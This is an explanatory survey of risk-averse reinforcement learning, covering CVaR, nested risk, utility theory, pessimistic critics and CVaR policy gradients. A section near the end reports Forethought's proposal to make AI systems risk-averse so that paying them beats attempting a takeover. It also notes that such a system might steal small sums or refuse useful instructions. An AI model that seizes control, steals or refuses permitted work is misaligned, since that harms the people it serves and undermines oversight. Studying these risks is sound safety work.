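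Gagne and Dayan also compared the three versions in a simulated gridworld. The agent starts in the top left corner. It receives a reward of 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom into lava. It can slip downwards on any move, and is twice as likely to slip when moving right as when moving left. All three agents used CVaR over the worst 18% of outcomes, and Gagne and Dayan computed each agent's best policy by dynamic programming.

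The precommitted agent heads for the goal from every square, even along the edge of the lava. If it had started in the bottom row with the same 18% setting, it would have gone left and quit. When it reaches that row later, it keeps going because it already counted those squares among the worst outcomes at the start. The agent that reapplies CVaR sets out for the goal but turns back if it slips into the second or third row. The nested agent quits at once. At much higher or lower settings the three policies become more alike, and they coincide at the extremes.

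So two designers who both ask for "CVaR at 18%" can get agents that make opposite first moves. The gridworld doesn't establish which agent is right. The precommitted agent gets the best static CVaR from the start, but *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* notes that static risk can let an agent visit high-risk states as long as the risk of the whole trajectory stays under control. Such visits may be unacceptable where safety is critical.

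### The case for nesting

The main argument for nested risk comes from a theorem Ruszczyński proved in 2010. Ruszczyński and Yang (2023), in *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning*, restate it for costs, and it works the same way for rewards. At each step, the agent assigns a single value to the current and future rewards. A future without rewards is worth 0, higher rewards never lower the value, and a reward received now is added to the value of the rest. Time consistency means that if two plans give the same reward now, and the agent is certain to value the first at least as highly as the second at the next step, it must also value the first at least as highly now.

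Under these conditions the value has to be nested. Suppose we replace all the rewards from the next step onwards with a single reward at that step, equal to the value the agent will then put on them. The agent will be indifferent between the two at the next step, so by time consistency it is indifferent now. The current value is therefore the current reward plus a one-step risk measure of the next step's value.

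If the measure at each step depends only on the current state and the odds of the next one, it is a Markov risk measure, and a version of the Bellman equation holds:

v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γρ( v(S′) ) }

The policy that picks the maximising action in each state is the best of all policies, including those that use the whole history. This requires the measure to be coherent: in addition to being translation invariant and monotone, it must scale with the rewards and never penalise diversification. CVaR and the expectile with κ between 0 and 1 are both coherent.

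Lam, Verma and colleagues (2023) choose nested risk in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Coherent Risk Measures and Non-linear Function Approximation* because it is time consistent and has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Static risk can be much harder. For static value at risk, Petrik notes that the best policy depends on the history, that no ordinary Bellman equation holds, and that finding the policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel argue in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming* that relying on Bellman's principle already determines how risk in the return can enter the problem.

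Other risk measures fit the same scheme. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes* (Shen, Stannat and Obermayer, 2011) builds a framework of "risk maps" that covers measures from finance, operations research and behavioural economics. The framework allows unbounded costs and uses dynamic programming to solve both discounted and average-risk problems.

However, a static agent can still carry out its plans. The theorem concerns how an agent values the future at successive steps, which Gagne and Dayan distinguish from whether the agent does what it planned. The precommitted agent does, but it has to remember how lucky it has been so far, and it may value the same square differently on different visits. Ruszczyński and Yang acknowledge that dynamic programming is possible for some static measures, including CVaR, if the agent adds such information to its state. So the choice is partly between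 tracking the past and accepting compounding.

### What the agent pays

Nested risk is usually harder to learn from samples than expected return. In ordinary TD learning, one observed next state is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average, but it isn't enough for a general risk measure, which isn't linear in the probabilities. Lam and colleagues therefore assume access to a simulator that can draw several next states from the same state and action. The simulator doesn't have to supply rewards, but an agent learning only from a single run of experience couldn't use the method.

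The weighted TD rule avoids this problem by testing whether the weighted errors balance, rather than estimating the expectile directly. One sample is enough for an unbiased test. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, describe a similar method for CVaR, in which the agent chooses a threshold along with each action. With the threshold fixed, a single transition gives an unbiased estimate.

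For a broader class of measures, Ruszczyński and Zhang use small batches. The agent draws N possible next states, computes the risk of that batch, and averages the result over many batches. In one version, the risk of a batch is its worst draw. With two draws per batch, this version values B at 10, because both draws must be heads for the lower one to be 40. The agent deliberately keeps N small and fixed, which gives a slightly different risk measure that it can estimate without bias.

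They prove an upper bound on the total shortfall from the best policy during learning. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it also contains the factor N^(H−1), where N is the batch size and H is the number of steps. With a batch size of 2 and 20 steps, that factor is 524,288. An upper bound doesn't prove that learning has to be this slow, but this one gives little reason to expect fast learning on long tasks, and one of their two experiments was a bandit problem with a short horizon.

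Some nested measures can't be learned reliably. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* proves this for every measure defined by a utility function that equals minus infinity for some loss. The worst-case measure is one example, because no finite number of samples can rule out a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Nested CVaR is learnable, but the paper's lower bound on the number of samples grows as 1/τ², so moving from the worst 10% of outcomes to the worst 1% multiplies it by 100.

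Large tasks add another difficulty, because the agent has to approximate values instead of storing each one in a table. Ruszczyński and Yang prove that their method of evaluating a policy converges if γ√(1 + d) is below 1, where γ is the discount factor and d measures how far the risk measure can distort the probabilities of the next state. CVaR over the worst 10% can make a rare bad state ten times as likely, so 1 + d can reach 10, and the guarantee then covers only discount factors below about 0.32. At 0.32, a reward three steps away counts for about 3% of its size. The method may still converge at higher discount factors.

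The stored number is also hard to interpret. Petrik points out that nested CVaR isn't law invariant, so two policies with the same distribution of returns can get different values, as C does with two flips and with one draw. He also compares policies on five test problems, using a static risk measure called the entropic value at risk. Policies optimised for nested CVaR scored below risk-neutral policies on all five. A static measure favours methods that optimise static risk, but the risk-neutral policies weren't optimised to limit risk at all and still did better. Nested CVaR can therefore be worse than ignoring risk if a designer cares only about the distribution of the final return. However, an agent that cares when uncertainty resolves may have a reason to value the two versions of C differently.

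## Is a risk-adjusted value a distortion or the agent's real utility?

An agent that stores 10 for option B, whose average payment is 20, may be making a mistake, or it may have recorded what B is worth to it. Which is true depends partly on what the rewards measure. If they are money or points, the agent can have good reason to value a risky option that averages 20 below a sure 20. If they measure how much the agent wants each outcome, they already reflect its caution.

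### What a utility already contains

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions under which an agent ranks gambles by their expected utility, the probability-weighted average of some utility function u over the possible outcomes. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness), and its rankings never run in a circle (transitivity). If it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some mixture of X and Z is as good as Y (continuity). If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z, whatever Z is (independence). The agent's rankings determine u except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary.

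Choices between gambles fix the rest of the scale. Suppose u(0) = 0 and u(80) = 1. The utility of 15 is then the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between 15 for sure and a chance p of winning 80. For an agent with exponential utility and λ = −0.05, that probability is about 0.54, although 15 is less than a fifth of 80. So the utility of 15 already reflects how much the agent dislikes risk.

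A further risk adjustment would count this caution twice. For a milder agent with λ = −0.02, utility can be scaled so that payments of 15 and 40 are worth 25.9 and 55.1. B's average utility is then 27.5, so the agent prefers B to A. If a designer uses these utilities as rewards and also trains the agent with the weighted TD rule at κ = 0.5, which values a coin flip at a quarter of its prize, B's score falls to 13.8. The agent then takes A, which scores 25.9, contrary to the preferences built into the rewards.

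If the rewards are dollars, the agent can legitimately apply the same curve to the total. B's certainty equivalent is then about 16.1, which is the right number for comparing B with a sure payment. The agent should turn down a sure 16 and accept a sure 17. It will still earn 20 per play on average, so 16.1 is not a forecast.

Expected utility alone doesn't guarantee that rewards can be added up. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward that depends only on the current situation can capture an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions and a fifth. The fifth comes from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which examines Sutton's claim that all goals amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) has a similar extra condition, additivity. Without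 it, the agent may need a second signal at each step that multiplies the value of everything that follows.

Exponential utility shows what the multiplier does. If u(x) = 1 − e^(λx), with λ negative and no discounting, then

u(r + x) = u(r) + e^(λr) · u(x)

A reward r received now adds u(r) and shrinks the utility of all later rewards by the factor e^(λr). Ordinary rewards cannot represent this shrinking.

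### Can new rewards replace a risk measure?

Applying a nonlinear function to each reward can lead to different actions from applying it to the total. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total winnings, and it has one last choice between A, which pays 15 for certain, and B, which pays 0 or 40 with equal probability. If it has already won 5, the options tie, because √20 is the average of √5 and √45. With less than 5 it should take A, and with more it should take B. An agent that takes the square root of each reward separately chooses A however much it has won, because √15 is about 3.87 and the average of √0 and √40 is about 3.16.

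An agent whose utility depends on its total reward therefore has to include the reward accumulated so far in its state. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows that there are few exceptions. In undiscounted tasks of fixed length, ordinary dynamic programming can exactly optimise only linear and exponential utilities, even if it tracks the full distribution of returns.

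Ido Greenberg, a researcher on risk-averse reinforcement learning, argues in an essay that redefining the rewards cannot replace an explicit risk measure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a theorem that supports this. If two reward functions rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So a designer can't find new rewards whose return is a logarithmic, power, exponential or quadratic function of the old return.

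Skalse and Abate discuss the theorem's limits. It covers every conceivable sequence, but many sequences are impossible in any particular environment. If only one path leads to each state, as in the coin game, the designer can work out the running total from the state and give any function of it as reward. However, the designer must know the environment in detail, and the same rewards could produce different behaviour elsewhere.

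The theorem also requires the new rewards to rank all policies correctly. A designer who cares only about the best policy can often get it by giving a reward of +1 for each action that policy would take and −1 for any other. But this requires knowing the best policy in advance, which is what learning is meant to find.

A more practical way around the theorem is to change the state. *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization* (Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues, 2022) adds to it the discounted total so far and the weight that discounting gives to the next reward. The agent receives no reward until the task ends, when it receives the chosen utility function of the total. Maximising expected reward in this new task is the same as maximising expected utility in the original, so one can use any risk-neutral algorithm. The method assumes that every episode ends within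 some fixed time.

CVaR needs one more step, because its formula contains a threshold z that depends on the policy. If z is fixed, the final reward for a total of X is z − max(z − X, 0)/τ. For CVaR over the worst 90% of outcomes (τ = 0.9), A scores 15 and B averages 6.7 with a threshold of 15. With a threshold of 40, A scores 12.2 and B averages 17.8. The true CVaR is 15 for A and 17.8 for B, so B is better, but the agent learns this only if it tries the higher threshold.

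Bisi and colleagues alternate between improving the policy and resetting the threshold. A learner that starts with a threshold of 15 can get stuck, because it picks A, and 15 is the best threshold for A. Their method is therefore guaranteed to converge only to a local optimum. Optimising a risk measure directly can trap a learner in a similar way. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) observe that standard methods often ignore high-return strategies because they focus on the worst returns. They also prove that a local-optimum barrier is inevitable under certain conditions.

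Greenberg's argument therefore holds for rewards defined on the original state. For utility functions, it fails once the state includes the running total of rewards. For CVaR, redefined rewards can be enough within each round of training, but a separate procedure still has to find the threshold.

### A thousand choices

Suppose the agent now chooses between A and B 1,000 times, with an independent coin flip each time. Always choosing B brings 20,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 20 × √1,000, or about 632. Always choosing A brings exactly 15,000. An agent that values B at 10 picks A every time and almost surely ends up with about 5,000 less than it would have by choosing B. B would do worse only if fewer than 375 of the 1,000 flips landed heads, which has a probability of less than one in 100 trillion.

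A value of 10 can still be right for a single flip. An agent with square-root utility and no money also values one play of B at 10, but it values the whole series at about 19,995. It plays B because it applies its utility function to the total, whereas the agent that loses 5,000 adjusts for risk on each flip separately.

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson warned against concluding that repetition makes any favourable bet acceptable. A colleague had turned down a coin flip between winning $200 and losing $100, but was willing to take a hundred such flips. Samuelson pointed out that the spread of the total grows with the number of bets, as it does from 20 to 632 in the example here, and only the spread of the average shrinks. He also proved that someone who maximises expected utility, and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach, must refuse the series too. They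 would refuse the last bet whatever the earlier results, so the second-to-last bet becomes the last and they would refuse that too, and so on back to the first.

The proof applies to exponential utility, so the agent with λ = −0.05 that turned down ten plays of B also turns down 1,000. The agent satisfies every von Neumann-Morgenstern condition, yet few people would want it to manage their money. Its coefficient looks moderate for a prize of 40 but is extreme for totals in the thousands. The proof doesn't apply to the square-root agent, which takes B whenever it holds more than 5.

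The expected total can also be a poor guide when winnings multiply instead of adding up. Suppose an agent can stake any part of its wealth on B's terms, so that a stake of 15 returns 40 on heads and nothing on tails. Staking everything each round gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by a third per round and reaches about 18 times the starting amount after ten rounds. But the agent has any money left only if all ten flips land heads, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

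In 1956 John Kelly proposed maximising the expected logarithm of wealth instead. In this game, that means staking a fifth of one's wealth each round, so heads multiplies it by 4/3 and tails by 4/5. With 50 heads and 50 tails, wealth grows about 25-fold. In the long run, a bettor who follows this policy almost surely overtakes anyone who keeps staking a different fraction. Samuelson replied that the policy still isn't best for everyone, because people whose utility isn't logarithmic can reasonably weigh the rare very good and very bad runs differently.

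An agent whose real utility is logarithmic needs no separate risk measure. The logarithms of the growth factors add up to the logarithm of total growth, so the agent can use them as step-by-step rewards and learn the plain expected value of their sum.

### Caution beyond curved utility

Some common attitudes to risk don't fit any utility function. In 1953 Maurice Allais compared two choices. The first is between a million for sure and a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second.

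With amounts in millions, the first choice implies that 0.11 u(1) is greater than 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0), and the second implies the opposite. No utility curve can satisfy both. Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, at first made the same choices. He then laid them out as draws from 100 numbered tickets and saw that, in each choice, 89 tickets pay the same whichever option he takes, so he changed one of his answers. Defenders of the original choices reply that those 89 tickets matter because they determine whether an option is safe.

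In Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987, the value of money is linear and caution comes from how the agent weights probabilities. The agent ranks outcomes from worst to best and gives extra weight to the bad ones. Marthe and colleagues call such measures distorted means, and CVaR is one of them. The main objection is that an agent with these preferences can reverse a plan when it reaches a later choice, as Gagne and Dayan's agent did when it reapplied CVaR. Because money counts linearly, the agent also treats a gamble for 40 cents the same way as one for 40 million dollars.

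In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak combines a utility function with weights on probabilities. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

u(worse) + r(p) · [ u(better) − u(worse) ]

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The function u describes how much the agent wants each outcome, while r describes how much a chance of doing better counts against the danger of doing worse. With linear utility and r(p) = p², B is worth a quarter of 40, which is 10 again. Buchak argues that a rational agent may care about features of the whole gamble, such as its worst case, that an average of utilities leaves out.

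Critics object that breaking the independence condition exposes an agent to money pumps, sequences of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. The agent may also pay money to avoid free information. Buchak accepts that such an agent can have reason to avoid information but denies that this makes it irrational. Her theory also doesn't justify taking A 1,000 times. With the same r, an agent that judges the series as a whole values the series at about 19,640 and plays B.

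These preferences are also harder to optimise. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies a method that works with whole distributions of returns. The paper gives examples of objectives beyond expected utility that the method can optimise in fixed-length tasks, but leaves open whether the method can optimise any such objectives in endless discounted tasks.

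Matthew Rabin's calibration argument (2000) starts with someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse a coin flip between losing $10 and winning $11 at every level of wealth. Rabin proved that this person must also refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and winning any amount. To explain the first refusal, the utility curve has to bend so sharply that further gains soon become almost worthless. Rabin concluded that aversion to small risks must have another source, such as a special dislike of losses. Critics reply that few people would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, and that utility could depend on gains and losses instead of total wealth.

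### When the timing of news matters

Expected utility of the total also doesn't depend on when the agent learns the outcome. David Kreps and Evan Porteus dropped this restriction in 1978. In their theory, an agent can prefer to learn the outcome of a gamble earlier or later, even if the news won't change what it does. A nested value can express such a preference.

Suppose B's payment arrives in two steps, and the agent learns the result of the flip after either the first step or the second. With γ = 0.9 and λ = −0.05, the nested entropic value is about 9.7 if the agent learns early and 9.2 if it learns late, so it would give up about 0.5 to learn one step sooner. Under the nested expectile at κ = 0.5, option C is worth 5 with two visible flips and 8 with a single draw, so the agent would pay up to 3 to avoid seeing the first flip on its own. A designer can ask whether the person who bears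 the risk would make these payments. If not, the differences in value come from the algorithm and don't represent that person's preferences.

In 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a widely used version of this theory:

V = [ (1 − β) c^ρ + β ( E[ V′^a ] )^(ρ/a) ]^(1/ρ)

Here c is what the agent consumes now, V′ is its value next period, and β measures its patience. The parameter ρ sets how willing it is to shift consumption over time, and a sets its attitude to risk. Ordinary discounted utility is the special case where a = ρ, so one utility curve covers both, and the agent doesn't care when it learns how a risk turns out. An agent with a below ρ prefers to learn early.

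The preference for learning the future early can become implausibly strong. In 2014 Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki calculated that, with parameters common in finance, an agent would give up roughly a quarter of its lifetime consumption to do so. So even if someone cares about timing, a particular nested value may overstate how much they care.

An agent may also care how its total return is divided over time, which a risk measure on the total doesn't capture. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (2026) considers financial problems where this matters. A preference for equal returns in every period worked for hedging but can be unsuitable elsewhere, so the paper proposes a measure that penalises uncertainty in each reward but lets the investor set a different target for each period. An investor who plans to earn nothing this month and 20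 next month is penalised only for uncertainty around those figures, not for the difference between them.

### Putting caution in an AI system's utility

*Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes giving AI systems a risk-averse utility function as a safety measure. The concern is that a system might end up with goals its developers didn't intend and try to seize control. Developers could pay it to cooperate instead, but a system that is risk-neutral about resources and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half the universe.

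Forethought therefore recommends training AI systems towards constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which is the exponential utility behind the entropic measure:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α is the size of the risk coefficient. With α = 0.01, as in the proposal's running example, a system would value B at about 18 and still choose it over A.

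Because utility can never exceed 1, even the whole universe is worth little more to the system than a few hundred dollars. Suppose a takeover would succeed with probability 50%, and the system thinks there is a 51% chance that humans would honour an offer of payment. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it prefer payment, since 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) is just above 0.50. If the system discounts future payments at 10% a year, about 10 cents a day, paid indefinitely, is worth the same amount.

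Too much caution creates a different danger, because a very risk-averse system might steal a small sum that it is almost sure to get. Forethought compares a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating with a 99% chance of getting $10 by stealing. At α = 0.01, the expected utilities are about 0.50 and 0.09, so the system cooperates. With the same payments, it would steal if α were above about 0.07. A much smaller α could also work, but cooperation would cost more. At α = 0.000001, the system is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and its cooperation costs about $3.94 million.

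The caution is in the utility function, so the system doesn't need to distort its forecasts. It can estimate a 50% chance of success as 50% and still turn down the gamble. One of the proposed training methods keeps the existing rewards and adds real payments, set so that the utility of the system's wealth rises in proportion to its reward. If each success adds 0.1 to utility, the first earns about $10.50 and the ninth about $69. The rewards then measure utility, and an ordinary learner can maximise their expected sum without another adjustment. The method can't teach caution when the return has only two possible values, because any agent would then maximise its chance of the higher one.

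Forethought prefers CARA partly because a CARA system wouldn't take bigger risks as it grew richer, unlike one with square-root or logarithmic utility. Trainers could also judge its choices without knowing how much wealth it thinks it has. Forethought rejects theories like Buchak's because they violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. It also argues from Samuelson's result that a CARA agent would stay cautious even if it realised that it, or many copies of it, would face the same choice repeatedly.

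At α = 0.01, the system would refuse any coin flip that risks losing $70, however large the prize. Rabin took such refusals as a reason to doubt that expected utility describes people, but here the same risk aversion makes a takeover unattractive to the system. Forethought concedes that the preferences look unwise to humans and argues only that they are stable.

The curve has an upper limit but no lower one, which causes one of the problems Forethought admits. At α = 0.01, a loss of 2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, so a one-in-100-million chance of it outweighs any possible gain. A system that cared only about human welfare might refuse useful instructions, or do something far worse, to avoid a tiny risk of catastrophe. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with unconstrained welfare maximisation. It also admits that payment won't deter a system that is almost certain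 it could take over, and that training for caution could have unexpected effects on a system's wider character.

Developers can't safely offer a system a real chance to take over the world, so they would have to rely on caution learned from small gambles. Forethought suggests training with prizes below $1,000 and testing with prizes up to $100,000. It reports that in initial experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

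## What does a learner lose, and gain, by training on risk-adjusted values?

While an agent is still learning, its value estimates contain errors and its data depend on the actions it currently tends to choose. Adjusting for risk at that stage can either help the agent find a good option or keep it from finding one, even if the same adjustment would make no difference to an agent with the correct outcome probabilities.

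### Pessimistic critics

Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate values. Suppose two actions are each worth 20, and the agent's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. Q-learning uses the higher estimate as the value of the state, so that value is on average 0.56σ too high. With three such actions, the average excess is 0.85σ. The excess then spreads to earlier states, because TD learning uses the estimated values of later states as targets.

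TD3 and SAC, two widely used algorithms from 2018, counter this with a second critic. Both are actor-critic methods, in which a critic network estimates values and an actor network learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Two critics estimate each value, and the lower estimate goes into the TD target. Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, analyse this rule by writing the lower estimate as the mean minus half the gap:

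min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

If both critics are right on average, and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, then Q₁ − Q₂ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √2·σ. Its mean absolute value is its standard deviation times √(2/π), so the average gap is 2σ/√π. Half of that is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. In practice, the two critics learn from the same data and targets, so their errors are correlated and the reduction is smaller, about 0.18σ at a correlation of 0.9.

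The correction works fairly well when errors are independent. If the agent takes the lower estimate for each action and then the highest of those, its estimate of the state's value is on average 0.10σ too low with two actions and 0.13σ too high with three.

As a side effect, the agent treats its own ignorance like a risk in the world. Suppose that after a few plays of the coin game, both critics value A at 15, but one values B at 14 and the other at 26. The agent uses the lower estimate for each option, 15 for A and 14 for B, so it chooses A. The critics' disagreement lowers B's value from 20 to 14, and it would lower the value of a sure payment of 20 by just as much if they disagreed about it equally. After thousands of plays of B, both critics would value it at close to 20 and the reduction would almost disappear, although the coin would be as risky as ever. But an agent that always chooses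 A never plays B enough to correct its estimates.

Nauman and Cygan (2023), in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, an earlier version of the same work, contrast this with CVaR and distributional methods, which respond to outcome risk. They treat the critics' estimates as draws from a distribution of possible values, and calculate how much value an agent with exponential utility would give up to avoid that uncertainty. As with outcome risk, this amount is roughly proportional to the variance. On this reading, TD3 and SAC are averse to the risk of error in the critics' estimates.

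The match is only approximate, because taking the lower estimate subtracts a standard deviation rather than a variance. With estimates of 14 and 26, taking the lower one subtracts 6 from their mean, and a suitable utility coefficient gives the same reduction. If the gap then doubled, the penalty with that coefficient would rise to 24, while taking the lower estimate would subtract 12. Taking the lower estimate is more like the measure that Ruszczyński and Zhang used, the worse of two draws, but applied to estimates instead of outcomes.

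The reductions also accumulate over time, as they do with nested risk. At γ = 0.99, an average reduction of 1 at every step would eventually lower the values by 99. Averaging the two critics afterwards wouldn't recover the plain value, because both have learned from lowered targets.

Pessimism limits overestimation in the TD targets but discourages exploration, so Nauman and Cygan use two actors. A pessimistic actor supplies the actions for the targets and for final evaluation. An optimistic actor collects the data and favours actions on which the critics disagree. A penalty keeps the optimistic actor close to the pessimistic one, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty and the degree of optimism during training.

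The tests covered 30 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, with a million steps per task and ten runs each. The method needed only 60% of the steps to match the final score of its best competitor, from a group that included TD3 and SAC, and it took about 15% more computing time than SAC. In a smaller test on 15 tasks, using the optimistic actor for everything cut the score to between 8% and 17% of the full method's. The two-actor design therefore reduces how much pessimism hinders exploration, but its critics still store pessimistic values.

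### Deliberately low values

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of past experience and can't try an action to see whether its estimate is right. Kumar and colleagues introduced Conservative Q-Learning for this setting in 2020. It adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data. For one state with a fixed policy and values in a table, the result is

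Q(a) = m(a) − c · ( π(a)/d(a) − 1 )

In this formula, m(a) is the ordinary target, π(a) is the policy's probability of choosing the action, d(a) is the action's share of the data, and c sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the policy chooses A and B equally often, but B makes up only 10% of the data. With c = 2, B's value falls from 20 to 12 and A's rises from 15 to 15.9, so the agent then prefers A. The adjustment doesn't depend on the variance of B's payment. It also doesn't quite measure how little the agent knows about B, because with c fixed, B's value falls by the same amount whether B was 10% of a hundred plays or 10% of a million.

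If an agent's learned values are very low when it starts to collect its own data, a mediocre new action may return more than the stored value of a better one. The agent then switches to the mediocre action, and its performance drops before it recovers. Cal-QL (Nakamoto et al., 2023) addresses this by keeping the learned values from falling below those of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the original training data.

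Implicit Q-Learning (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids evaluating actions that are missing from the data. It estimates the value of the best available action with an expectile above one half, the optimistic counterpart of the cautious expectile that Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule learns. Taking a high expectile over next states too would overvalue actions that led to good outcomes by luck. The method therefore takes the expectile only over actions and uses a second network to average over next states.

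### Telling ignorance from chance

An agent may have good reason to avoid outcome risk while seeking out what it doesn't know, and a single pessimism setting can't do both. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) estimates outcome risk and model uncertainty separately with two auxiliary networks. Each network predicts a set of quantiles that approximates the distribution of the return. Differences between the networks' predictions for the same quantile indicate model uncertainty, while spread that both networks predict indicates outcome risk.

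Suppose each network describes B with two numbers, one for tails and one for heads. The first network predicts 4 and 38, and the second predicts −2 and 44. Half the average squared difference between their predictions is 18, which estimates the model uncertainty. The covariance between their predictions is 391, which estimates the outcome risk and is close to the true variance of 400. The variance within a single network's predictions is a less accurate estimate of outcome risk, at 289 for the first and 529 for the second. Clements and colleagues prove that this estimate is biased, because it includes some of the network's own error.

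Their agent keeps a third network for the ordinary value estimate. When choosing an action, it subtracts a multiple of the outcome risk from that estimate, then adds random noise in proportion to the model uncertainty. The noise makes the agent try unfamiliar actions more often without counting them as dangerous. Neither adjustment changes the stored value.

Clements and colleagues tested the agent on a small grid with a cliff, where a path along the edge has an expected return of 4.8 and a safe path always returns 4. On the edge, wind has a 5% chance of blowing the agent off. Two cautious versions both learned the safe path, but the one that used the spread within a single network overestimated the outcome risk, took longer to identify the path and fell more often. On five simplified Atari games, a risk-neutral version scored higher than three standard algorithms. That result supports using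 model uncertainty for exploration, but it doesn't test caution. The agent measures uncertainty only about its next target, not the whole return.

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2020) separates outcome risk from model uncertainty by changing where the agent applies its utility function. For outcome risk, the agent applies the function to each possible return. For model uncertainty, it calculates the expected return under each model of the world that it considers possible, then applies the function to those expected returns.

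Suppose the agent knows that B's coin is fair. There is only one model, with an expected return of 20, so an agent averse only to model uncertainty values B at 20. Now suppose the coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent thinks each equally likely. The expected return is 40 under one model and 0 under the other, and with λ = −0.05 the agent values B at 11.3. One flip would reveal which coin it is. An agent that applies the same utility to each return values B at 11.3 in both cases.

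Eriksson and Dimitrakakis argue that model uncertainty matters more than outcome risk in reinforcement learning, since an agent usually starts out knowing little about an environment that may be nearly deterministic. On a chain of states with little randomness, all the methods they tested found the same behaviour. In a harder version, each episode used a different chain and the agent didn't know which. Only their own method found a good risk-averse policy there. But however many episodes the agent trains on, it still starts each new one not knowing the chain, so someone who cares about results across episodes could equally call this uncertainty outcome risk.

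Several other techniques can provide such estimates. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out four requirements for separating the two uncertainties during training and testing, and gives evidence that methods from supervised learning can meet them.

### Learning only from the worst episodes

Caution about outcomes can also waste data. A policy gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, making an action more likely if it led to good returns. To optimise CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes, the standard version runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst 5% of them. It uses 20 episodes from a batch of 400, or four at the 1% level.

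The agent can also miss a good strategy that it has tried. The method weights each of the worst episodes by how far its return falls below the cut-off. Suppose an agent starts by choosing A, B and C equally often. It wins nothing in about 42% of its plays, so the worst 5% are all zeros and the cut-off is zero. Every weight is then zero, so the policy doesn't change, even though always choosing A would guarantee a return of 15.

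Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". In their maze, a short path leads past a spot where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes 32 points on average, while a longer path avoids the guard. The long path has the better CVaR at 5%. An agent trained with the standard method took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the worst episodes all ran out of time with the same return of −32, so the agent learned nothing from them.

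Larger batches don't help the agent escape. If a quarter of all episodes share the same lowest return, and the agent learns from the worst 5% of 400 episodes, its chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. Greenberg and colleagues' bound on that chance shrinks exponentially as the batch grows, because a larger batch is less likely to contain too few lowest-return episodes to fill the worst 5%.

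The proposed remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The agent first learns from all episodes, then gradually restricts its learning to the worst ones, reaching the target fraction after 80% of training. Meanwhile, a sampler makes bad conditions more common, and the algorithm reweights the results to compensate. In the maze, the first part alone led to the short path, and the second part alone left the agent unable to learn from successful episodes, but together they found the long path. In a driving simulation at the 1% level, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% relative to the baselines, while the standard method had a worse CVaR than an agent that ignored risk. CeSoR needs some control over the training conditions, which is easier to get in a simulator than on a road.

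Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe three remedies that don't need this control:

- In 2024, Luo and colleagues mixed a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, which works mainly when caution changes the best action in only a few states.
- In the same year, Kim and Min trained a network to predict whether an episode would end among the worst, and used the prediction to reweight its rewards.
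- In 2025, Mead and colleagues capped every return at the cut-off for the best policy, so that an agent could learn from all episodes with an ordinary risk-neutral method.

In the coin game at the 5% level, the right cap is 15. The capped payments average 15 for A, 7.5 for B and 3.75 for C, so an ordinary learner would learn to choose A. But the designer has to know or estimate the cap. An estimate from the random player's results would be zero, which would give all three options the same score.

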